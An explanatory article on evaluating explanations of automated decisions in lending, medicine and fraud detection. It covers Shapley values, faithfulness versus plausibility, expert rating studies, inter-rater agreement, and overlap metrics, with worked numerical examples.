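# Expert validation and quantitative metrics of explanations for automated decisions

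## Explanations of automated decisions and two questions about their quality

Banks, payment companies and hospitals use statistical models to score loan applications, flag transactions as possible fraud and read X-rays. Many of these models combine too many quantities for anyone to follow a single decision by looking at the model. Developers therefore add software that produces an explanation of why the model gave a particular output. People who rely on these explanations need a way to tell good ones from bad ones.

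When a bank refuses a loan because its model gave the application a high risk score, it may send the applicant a letter listing reasons such as heavy debt, missed payments and a short time in the current job. An experienced credit officer can judge whether those are sensible reasons to refuse a loan, but cannot tell from the letter whether the model based its score on them.

The United States requires such a letter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which works only if a lender cannot give an innocuous reason in place of the real one. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, therefore requires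 reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant, and the bureau thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Under the bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains sample letters, a lender cannot comply by ticking the closest reason on a printed list if the model used a different factor. The bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and cut another part of the regulation in 2026, but neither change removed the duty to give reasons.

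European law takes a similar position. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the people affected must receive a description of the procedure "actually applied" in a form they can understand, and handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement.

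### The main kinds of explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020, and sorted the explanations into fourteen categories by form. The most common was feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a loan decision, the features are things like debt and income, and the user might see a bar chart in which debt has the longest bar.

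For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and a list of several thousand numbers would be hard to read. The software instead overlays the numbers on the image as a saliency map, also called a heatmap. On a chest X-ray, the brightest patch marks the region that contributed most to the output.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might explain that it would have approved the applicant with half the debt. The European court had this form in mind when it suggested telling people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Counterfactuals differ from other forms of explanation in the question they answer, but they can come as text, numbers or altered pictures, so Nauta and colleagues do not give them their own category.

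Explanations can also be written in ordinary sentences. Some systems derive the sentences from a feature attribution, so the text is only as good as the attribution. In others, a language model writes the text, and the procedure may not tie it to the computation that produced the decision. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such text can be fluent and persuasive and still miss what influenced the output.

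### Shapley values and a worked example

A feature attribution has to divide one output among several features, but there is no obvious way to do this when the features act together. The usual method for tabular data comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it jointly. Several researchers applied the rule to statistical models, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it the name SHAP and the form most practitioners know.

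The procedure starts from a reference applicant, someone to compare the real applicant with. Change the reference applicant's features to the real applicant's values, one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features have already changed, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. A feature's average step is its Shapley value. In symbols:

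$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of features and $S$ is a group of features that have already changed. $v(S)$ is the model's score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others keep the reference values. The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ changes next. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

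Now suppose the bank computes its risk score as

0.5 × debt + 0.3 × missed payments + 0.2 × short employment,

where each feature is 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is absent. The applicant has 1 on all three and scores 1.0. The reference applicant has 0 on all three and scores 0. Change debt first and the score rises to 0.5; add missed payments and it reaches 0.8; short employment brings it to 1.0. The other five orders produce steps of the same size, because the formula does nothing but add. The contributions are therefore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

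The contributions sum to 1.0, the whole gap between the two applicants. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get no credit, and that a feature never lose credit when a change to the model increases its effect. They proved that, among attributions that work by adding up contributions, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

Averaging over orders matters when features interact, and Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but only when an applicant has both. Whichever changes second is credited with the full 4 and the other with nothing, so each averages 2. Late payments and recent credit inquiries add 3 and 2.5 on their own, so a letter with room for two reasons will list those. Yet correcting either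 the credit history or the credit-use figure would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The arithmetic is right, but the letter is arguably the wrong one to send, since an applicant whose credit-use figure was a clerical error would have no prompt to check it.

The choice of reference matters at least as much. If the reference applicant has a debt value of 0.8, perhaps because that is the average among the bank's customers, and 0 for the other two features, debt's contribution falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. Missed payments, still at 0.3, then contribute the most, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that every feature attribution depends on assumptions and should be reported with its reference. Many references are possible. Oliveira e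 Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in the features that have not yet changed, for instance with fixed values or with values from other people's records.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for refusal letters this way, with an approved profile as the reference. Their example used a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an applicant close to the approval line instead, because the letter should show where the application fell short of qualifying. That seems right for a refusal letter, but a developer looking for errors in the model might reasonably want a different comparison.

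A contribution of 0.5 for debt is also not a forecast of what will happen if the applicant pays off the debt. Paying it off might also settle the missed payments, and if the bank then set that feature to 0 as well, the score would fall by 0.8 instead of 0.5. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

The same small model yields counterfactuals once the bank sets a cut-off, for example by refusing any score above 0.6. Without the debt, the applicant would score 0.5 and get the loan, but removing only the missed payments would give a score of 0.7, which is still a refusal. Removing both the missed payments and the short employment would also bring the score down to 0.5, so one refusal can have more than one correct counterfactual.

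### Faithfulness and plausibility

The credit officer's question is about plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The question about the model is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. These terms have been settled since *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing models, urged researchers to keep the two questions separate. The contributions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are faithful to the loan formula, given the reference applicant, and anyone can check them because the formula is visible, which is not the case with most real models.

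An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then supplies explanations for another model's decisions. If such a generator were used with the loan model, and credit officers tended to write about missed payments, it would tend to do the same, even for an applicant whose score came almost entirely from debt. A credit officer would still find the explanation plausible.

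US lending rules can produce the reverse case, an explanation that is faithful but baffling to most readers. If a scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car, and that was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must name "age of automobile", even though the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. Replacing it with a more sensible reason would make the letter look better but would also make it false.

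Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge's confidence in it has no basis.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation loses something by simplifying, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather know whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Shanklin and colleagues add that the word "faithful" leaves open what the explanation is supposed to be accurate about. Suppose the letter gives debt as its only reason, and the cut-off is 0.6 as before. If the letter means that the refusal depended on debt, it is correct, since the applicant would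 have passed without it. If it means that debt was enough for a refusal, it is wrong, since debt alone scores 0.5. Tests that delete features and measure the effect on the score can disagree because each relies on one reading or another.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field evaluated explanations on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which reviewers still use.

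Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a computed property as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation or the drop in the score when the software deletes the top feature. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, but choosing a good proxy is difficult. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate for kinds of explanation that studies with people had already validated.

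Human-grounded evaluation gives simplified tasks to people, who can be lay volunteers. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or name a change that would produce a different output.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real task, or a shortened version of it, and evaluators measure the outcome, such as whether loan officers catch more of the model's errors when they have explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to compare the results with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. This level of evaluation costs the most and tests most directly what the system is for, and it is rare. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, a third offered only hand-picked examples. Studies with users appeared in 22% of the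 papers, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, or about one paper in twenty. Computed measures, meanwhile, have multiplied. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected them from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups.

Success at a real task is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

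It is tempting to call expert review "qualitative" and metrics "quantitative", and the labels cause trouble. A credit officer who writes a paragraph about the refusal letter has given a qualitative judgement. One who rates it 4 out of 5 has given a number, and the number is still about what the officer finds convincing. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the choice between two explanations as a basic test of face validity "made quantitative". The form of a result and its subject vary independently:

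| What the explanation is compared with | Result in words | Result as a number |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A credit officer's comments on the letter | The officer's rating from 1 to 5 |
| The model | An engineer's notes on where the letter departs from the scoring formula | The fall in the risk score after deleting debt |

Whether an evaluation involves people does not determine whether it measures plausibility or faithfulness. One popular metric calculates how much an explanation overlaps with the reasons experts consider right. It can run automatically, but Nauta and colleagues rightly classify it under coherence, their term for plausibility. Forward simulation requires human participants, yet Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the tests of faithfulness because it compares the output people infer from the explanation with the model's actual output.

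## Asking experts to rate explanations

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is plausible by showing it to experts in the field. An expert sees a case, the model's prediction and the explanation, then rates the explanation on a scale. A credit officer, for example, might rate how well the feature attribution for a refused loan matches the reasons a careful lender would give. Researchers need no access to the model's internals, and they can get a percentage from a few hours of experts' time.

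*Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* (Cheong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical study of this kind, on software that identifies types of white blood cell in microscope images. Nine laboratory staff qualified to read blood films looked at 18 images with the model's predictions and explanations based on Shapley values, and said whether the reasons matched their own. They could agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree or disagree, and 96.9% of their answers were positive. The value of such a figure depends on which cases the researchers show, whom they ask, how they word the questions and how they count the answers.

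### Choosing cases and raters

Researchers can pick cases by hand or draw them at random from those the model will be used on. Hand-picking can inflate the ratings, because almost anyone will approve of a tidy explanation of a clear-cut case. Cheong and colleagues do not describe how they chose their 18 images.

Researchers who draw explanations at random for experts to rate must still decide whether to include cases the model got wrong. Dindorf, Dully and colleagues (2026), in *Human-centered evaluation of statistical parametric mapping and explainable machine learning*, studied software that looks for faulty recordings of the pressure under people's feet, such as a recording of someone wearing shoes. In a pilot, when participants saw a wrong prediction, the error affected how they judged the explanation, which spoiled the comparison between two explanation methods. The researchers therefore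 drew ten explanations from correctly classified recordings only. This made the comparison cleaner, but the ratings don't cover wrong predictions, for which users most need an explanation.

The blood-cell study has the same problem on a small scale. One explanation satisfied only six of the nine raters. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to some raters identifying the cell as a reactive lymphocyte, whereas the study labelled it a "large granular lymphocyte". Their disagreement with the diagnosis therefore lowered the explanation's rating.

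Panels are usually small, because experts are busy and expensive. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited one of the larger ones for *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, which compared three types of explanation for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They offered nurses and physicians a $50 gift card. Of the 62 people who started the questionnaire, 39 finished it, taking 48 minutes on average. Those who finished may well have been more interested in explanations than those who gave up.

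The panel's makeup also affects the results. After working through the cases, the physicians considered explanations more important than they had before, while the nurses' opinion did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses follow set protocols more often and so have less use for explanations. They also found that clinicians who already trusted machine learning reported understanding the explanations better.

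More experienced raters may give lower scores. In an experiment that Susanne Gaube and colleagues reported in 2021, physicians read chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had that label, but emergency and internal medicine physicians, who have less training in reading X-rays, did not. The experiment tested advice rather than explanations of a model, but the finding probably applies to explanations too. Beginners have fewer expectations to compare an explanation with and will miss omissions that a specialist would notice, so a study that recruits students or trainees and calls them experts is likely to report generous scores.

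### Wording the questions

Many researchers write their own questions, but some use published questionnaires, such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues introduced in 2018. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as that they understand from the explanation how the system works, and that the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, is useful for their goals, and lets them judge when to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues distinguished satisfaction from "goodness", which researchers assess themselves with a checklist before users see the explanation.

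Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020, borrowing its format from a standard questionnaire on the usability of software. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives a human expert a causal understanding in a particular setting. The expert responds to ten statements, for example that the data included the relevant causal factors, that the expert needed no help to understand the explanations, and that the explanations did not contradict one another. Each response $r_i$ scores from 1 to 5, and the result is the total divided by the maximum:

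$$\text{SCS}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i$$

The lowest possible score is 0.2, and someone who is neutral about every statement gives a score of 0.6. A reader who expects the scale to start at zero could mistake 0.6 for mild approval.

Standard wording lets researchers compare one study with another, which home-made questions rarely do. Both scales still measure plausibility, however.

Statements that all favour the system are another problem, because people tend to agree with questionnaire statements. Dindorf and colleagues avoided this by using seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as "clear" and "unclear" or "trustworthy" and "suspicious". They also randomised which adjective stood on the left, so that a participant who always ticked the same side would not bias the results.

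### Blinding, order and scoring

Raters who know that the researchers built one of the methods may rate it too generously. Dindorf and colleagues called their two methods A and B for this reason. These labels offered little disguise, because one method drew a green outline around suspicious areas and the other produced a red and blue heatmap, and people with long experience of such recordings might recognise either. The sixteen experts rated both methods favourably, with no statistically significant difference on any of the eight adjective pairs. This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the researchers calculated that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, a panel of sixteen had only about an even chance of detecting a large difference.

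Studies also need to account for the order in which experts see explanations. Brown and colleagues asked clinicians to rank the five features that mattered most for a patient, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. The clinicians revised less after later explanations. If the attribution chart had always come first, it would have looked more influential for that reason alone, so the researchers shuffled the order for every patient.

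Clinicians still rated attributions highest for increasing trust in the model's predictions, with an average of 0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the risk is high". All three averages lie between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When the researchers asked again at the end about each type in general, the differences in trust were no longer significant. Attributions also prompted the most changes to the rankings, but each attribution chart showed at least five features while the counterfactuals showed three to five, so the charts gave people more material for a list of five. Brown and colleagues warn that self-reported trust and understanding may not match objective measures.

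A score that counts partial agreement as positive can turn lukewarm responses into an impressive percentage. In the blood-cell study, nine raters and 18 images produced 162 answers, of which 157 (96.9%) were positive. The published share of full agreement was 78.4%, which corresponds to 127 answers, so the other 30 positive answers were "somewhat agree". People who choose that option presumably have a reservation, which the 96.9% figure doesn't reflect.

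The paper also reports a standard deviation of 8.35% for this average and a range of 94.4% to 100% for individual raters' agreement. These figures cannot both describe the raters, because nine numbers within a range of 5.6 points can have a standard deviation of at most about 2.9. The reported value fits the images. All nine raters approved the explanations for fifteen images, eight raters approved those for two, and six approved the one for the last image, and the standard deviation of those 18 percentages is 8.35. The error does not change the average, but it makes the raters look more varied than they were, since none of them rejected more than one explanation.

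Experts were likely to approve of these explanations however the classifier worked. Cheong and colleagues trained a simpler model to reproduce the classifier's answers from measurements such as cell area, roundness, colour and number of lobes in the nucleus, following a haematology textbook. They then computed Shapley values for the simpler model rather than for the classifier itself. An explanation built from those measurements is bound to resemble a haematologist's reasoning. The simpler model matched the classifier's answer about 99% of the time, but two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier might rely on shortcuts peculiar to their images.

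### Heartbeats, pregnancies and greenhouses

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve practising cardiologists, who read short reports that a language model had written from Shapley values for heartbeats on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, and seven thought it offered new clinical insights. The sample was small, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the nine out of twelve runs from 42.8% to 94.5%, so the survey does not establish that even half of cardiologists would be comfortable using the system.

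The questions and examples also favoured a good result. All five statements were favourable to the system, and the cardiologists saw the same sort of textbook beats that the paper uses to showcase the system. They rated whether the explanation of the normal beat was plausible, but only whether the explanation of the abnormal beat was clear, which is an easier test, even though a mistake about the abnormal beat would matter more to a patient. No one rated their trust in a prediction without a report, so "increases trust" rests on each cardiologist's guess about how they would otherwise have felt. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as formative and call for larger studies, but they also write that it directly addresses the "black box" problem, which a survey about how reports read cannot do.

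*Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* (Lella, Nabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful procedure. Three experts in obstetrics, endocrinology and metabolic risk in pregnancy independently reviewed the ten factors a model had ranked highest for each patient. They did not know which model had produced a list or what level of risk it had predicted. A factor counted as agreed if at least two of the three experts found it clinically plausible for that patient. Agreement was 82%, compared with 65% to 75% for simpler models.

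A two-out-of-three rule can raise the score, though. If each expert approves a factor with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two approve is

$$3p^2-2p^3.$$

With $p=0.73$, at least two of the three experts would approve 82% of the factors, and all three would approve 39%. Real experts share training and do not judge independently, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a reader needs the individual approval rates to know how small.

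The source of the 82% is also unclear, because Lella and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of who did the rating. In one, three experts rated every patient in the test set, which at 15% of 10,482 pregnancies would mean more than 15,000 judgements each. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the figure to five medical professionals who examined 300 randomly selected cases. Blinding is valuable, but it doesn't resolve this discrepancy.

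Experts gave less favourable ratings in an engineering study, *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026), which explains the actions of controllers that plan ahead. For example, a greenhouse controller might start cooling at 22°C, well below its limit of 25°C, because it forecasts that sunshine will otherwise push the temperature to 28°C. The experts rated explanations for a greenhouse, a building's heating and ventilation, and a chemical plant. On five-point scales, the average ratings were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy and 3.21 for trust. Each expert rated 26 scenarios, and there were 155 ratings in total, which implies about six experts.

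Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that these scores validate the quality of the explanations. That is generous, since the scores were close to the neutral midpoint of 3. Their reporting is better than their conclusion because they give a separate average for each quality. Readers can see that the response was lukewarm and that the experts found the explanations somewhat easier to follow than to trust. A pooled share of "positive" answers would have hidden both findings.

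### Whether the raters agree with one another

If two experts disagree about which explanations are good, their average says little about quality. The simplest check is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, but that share can be high by chance when both approve nearly everything. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

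Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each expert approved explanations at random, at their actual overall approval rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two credit officers review 100 explanations. Each approves 95, and they both approve 91:

| | Officer B approves | Officer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
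| Officer A approves | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Officer A rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two officers agree on 91 + 1 = 92 cases, so $p_o=0.92$. By chance they would both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the cases and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which gives $p_e=0.905$. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. It is so low because each officer objected to five explanations, and they had only one of those in common.

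If each officer had approved 50 explanations and they had still agreed on 92, the chance level would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. Kappa therefore depends on how many explanations there are to reject as well as on how well the raters agree. It is better to print the whole table, because 92% alone hides the officers' disagreement about the bad cases and 0.16 alone makes them seem more at odds than they were.

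Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, and Lella and colleagues used it for their three experts. It can also be calculated from the counts in the blood-cell study. With fifteen unanimous images, two with one dissenter and one with three, it comes to about 0.12. This is low even though the nine raters rarely disagreed. They had so few objections that the study can hardly show whether they would object to the same images.

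### Adding explanations that ought to fail

A panel that approves nearly every explanation may have seen excellent ones, or it may approve anything that looks professional. Researchers can test for this by mixing in control explanations that are random or deliberately irrelevant. For example, a credit officer might receive some letters that give another applicant's reasons. If the officer approves those as often as the genuine letters, the approval has little to do with the content. None of the studies described so far reports using such a control.

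In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) asked three radiologists to rate saliency maps for a model that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. One radiologist had more than ten years' experience and two were still in training. Each read 160 X-rays. For 140, the map was genuine, half made with a common method called GradCAM and half with a newer one based on the model's attention mechanism. Ten X-rays came with random maps made from smoothed noise, and another ten with artificial maps that the researchers built from existing outlines of the collapsed area. The radiologists gave a diagnosis after seeing the X-ray and the model's prediction, gave another after seeing the map, and then rated the map's usefulness from 1 to 5.

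The random maps are the baseline. Radiologists rated 47% of the attention-based maps and 39% of the GradCAM maps useful. Those percentages are much stronger evidence for the two methods if radiologists rated almost no random maps useful than if they rated a third of them useful. The paper's abstract omits the percentage for random maps, so someone who reads only the abstract cannot interpret the other two.

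The artificial maps show where the disease is but contain no information about the model. When the model had correctly detected a pneumothorax, radiologists found these maps useful in 19 of 30 ratings (63%), compared with 52% for the attention-based maps and 51% for GradCAM. With only 30 ratings, the gap could be due to chance. Still, the artificial maps did at least as well as the genuine ones, as we would expect if radiologists value a map for pointing at the right part of the lung.

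On some images, the genuine maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, instead of the disease itself. A model that relies on the tube is recognising patients who already have a diagnosis. A radiologist could call such a map useless because it misses the disease, or very useful because it reveals the model's reliance on the tube, and the usefulness scale does not distinguish these two senses of "useful". In a discussion after the study, participants said the maps had helped them notice this weakness. Their diagnoses barely changed, though, and across all readings they found 216 of 330 pneumothoraces with the maps and 211 without.

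A good control must look like a genuine explanation. Experts may reject noise because it is ugly, without considering whether it explains anything. A genuine explanation taken from another case is harder to dismiss on appearance. Controls also help with kappa, because they give raters something to reject. But a high kappa on a mixed set may show only that experts agree about the controls, so researchers should calculate it separately for the genuine explanations. Researchers have also used controls in fraud review, with analysts' decisions as the outcome.

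### Questions that raters cannot answer

Some questionnaires include questions that raters have no means of answering. Dindorf and colleagues had experts place explanations between "correct" and "incorrect", and Naagarajan and colleagues had them score accuracy. Other researchers ask participants to rate "faithfulness". Like the credit officer with the refusal letter, these raters cannot see what the model did, so they will probably rate whether the reasons are sensible instead.

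Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that evaluations of faithfulness should not use people's judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers who report such ratings as faithfulness scores encourage readers to think that someone checked the model.

Raters can assess accuracy if they get evidence about the model's behaviour. In the greenhouse example, an engineer could remove the temperature limit, run the controller again and see whether it still starts cooling at 22°C. If it does, the limit was not the reason, even if the explanation sounded sensible. Naagarajan and colleagues' software runs such tests when it selects an explanation, and a panel could base its accuracy scores on the results. Without such evidence, experts can only compare an explanation with what they already believe. Some researchers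 make that comparison explicit by collecting the experts' own reasons before showing them the model's.

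## Comparing explanations with reasons experts gave beforehand

Researchers can first ask experts what should matter in a decision, then calculate how closely the model's explanation matches their answers. For example, a credit officer might rank the figures that should decide a loan application, or a radiologist might outline the diseased part of an X-ray. *UNIREX* (2021), a paper on explanations for language models, treats this calculation and direct ratings of explanations as two ways of measuring plausibility.

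Asking experts for their reasons beforehand keeps a persuasive explanation from influencing their answers. A credit officer who reads that a model refused a loan because of the applicant's short time in their current job can easily think of why that makes sense, but might never have listed that reason unprompted. Researchers can also reuse the answers. Once radiologists have outlined the disease on several hundred X-rays, anyone can score a new explanation method against those outlines without asking the radiologists for more work.

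Experts list only the reasons that occur to them, so an explanation scores worse if it gives a sound reason they overlooked, even though they might have accepted that reason on seeing it. Like a rating, the comparison does not test the model.

### Credit analysts with 100 points to spend

El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts*, made this comparison at Tinubu Square, a French company that sells credit-risk assessments. They trained a model to predict whether a company would go out of business within a year. Four of the firm's risk analysts, working independently, each divided 100 points among ten features by how much each matters when rating a company. The researchers ranked the features by total points and compared this ranking with the model's, which they based on the average size of each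 feature's Shapley values.

| Feature | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Analyst 4 | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 liquidity | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| R1 solvency | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 80 |
| R2 solvency | 5 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 55 |
| R2 profitability | 10 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| R1 liquidity | 15 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Sales evolution | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Country | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 19 |
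| Time in business | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| R1 profitability | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| R3 profitability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The model's most important feature was R3 profitability, a ratio that measures how well a company uses its assets to generate earnings. The analysts ranked it last, with 5 points out of 400, all from one person. They cared most about whether a company could pay its bills soon, while the model gave more weight to profitability, time in business and location. R1 solvency, the ability to meet short-term debts, was the only feature important to both the analysts and the model.

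The table contains an error. Analyst 3's points add up to 110 instead of 100, and the four entries for R2 liquidity add up to 100, although the printed total is 90. Changing analyst 3's 30 for R2 liquidity to 20 corrects both sums, so the 30 is probably a typing error. The order of the features is the same either way.

The analysts also disagreed with one another. For example, they gave R2 profitability from 5 to 30 points. One way to measure agreement between two analysts is to take the smaller of their points for each feature and add these up. With the slip corrected, this gives 60 to 80 out of 100, depending on the pair. It is unreasonable to expect a model to match the experts more closely than they match each other.

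Some of the contrast with the model comes from how the researchers divided up the features. The analysts gave the three profitability ratios 75 points in total. Related ratios carry some of the same information, so a model may rely on one where an analyst would look at another. Country was a single item for the analysts, but the model had a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The analysts may also have been thinking of different companies from those the model assessed. El-Qadi and colleagues note that human analysts generally assess a company only when it asks for a substantial amount of credit.

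Even a clear disagreement would not show whether the model or the analysts were right, because the model was weak. On data from 2013 to 2018, which the researchers had kept out of training, its AUC was 0.75. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen failing company a higher risk score than a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision was 1.2%, so about one in eighty flagged companies went out of business. The published figures imply an overall failure rate of about 0.35%, so flagged companies were more likely than average to fail, but the model missed 85% of the failures. The model may have been wrong to rely on R3 profitability, or the analysts may undervalue that ratio. Finding out would require testing how well the ratio predicts failure.

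El-Qadi and colleagues hope that future metrics will assess an explanation's "fidelity, i.e., alignment, with human expert opinions". That phrase conflates fidelity to the model with agreement with experts. If the Shapley values are accurate, they are faithful to the model because they show that it favours a ratio the analysts ignore. An explanation that agreed better with the analysts would have hidden this difference, which is the study's most useful finding.

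### Fraud analysts' scores from 0 to 4

Analysts can also grade each feature separately. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, asked three professional fraud analysts to do this as part of a study that mainly used software to simulate such analysts. The analysts filled in a spreadsheet covering the 112 features of an online purchase. For each possible reason for a decision, such as a suspicious address, they scored every feature from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important). Each explanation showed six features, so its score is the average of eighteen numbers:

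$$\frac{1}{3\times 6}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{6}s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is analyst $i$'s score for the $j$-th feature in the explanation. The researchers then averaged over transactions.

They tested three feature attribution methods. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP use the structure of models built from decision trees, while LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for altered versions of a case. For fraudulent transactions, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, TreeSHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals. For legitimate transactions, all three scored between 1.22 and 1.28. The analysts explained that when nothing is wrong with a transaction, all the features are about equally important.

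A score just above 2, roughly half marks, is hard to interpret because Martin and colleagues don't report what six random features would score, or six picked by the analysts. When a transaction had several possible reasons, they used the one that gave the highest score, which inflates the scores of all three methods. The analysts had also taken part in an earlier experiment with explanations from the same methods, which may have influenced their scores.

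The formula doesn't penalise repetition either. Across all the transactions, LIME's explanations used only 31 of the 112 features, compared with 104 for TreeInterpreter. A method that always listed the analysts' six favourite features would score well without giving them any information about the particular transaction.

### Measuring overlap and rank

For images and signals, experts usually mark a region. Suppose software divides an X-ray into 100 equal squares and a radiologist marks 10 of them as diseased. The saliency map scores each square, so the researchers must choose a threshold above which a square counts as highlighted. At one threshold, the map highlights 20 squares, including 6 of the 10 that the radiologist marked.

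Two common measures compare the expert's region $A$ with the highlighted region $B$:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad\qquad \text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of squares the two regions share by the number in at least one of them, which gives 6/24 = 0.25. The Dice coefficient divides twice the number of shared squares by the sum of the two regions' sizes, which gives 12/30 = 0.40. Both scores describe the same overlap, since Dice always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but a paper that reports Dice will seem to have done better than one that reports IoU.

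If the researchers now lower the threshold until the map highlights 40 squares, including all 10 that the radiologist marked, IoU is 10/40 and Dice is 20/50, the same as before. A map that covers six-tenths of the disease fairly precisely gets the same scores as one that covers all of it by highlighting two-fifths of the picture.

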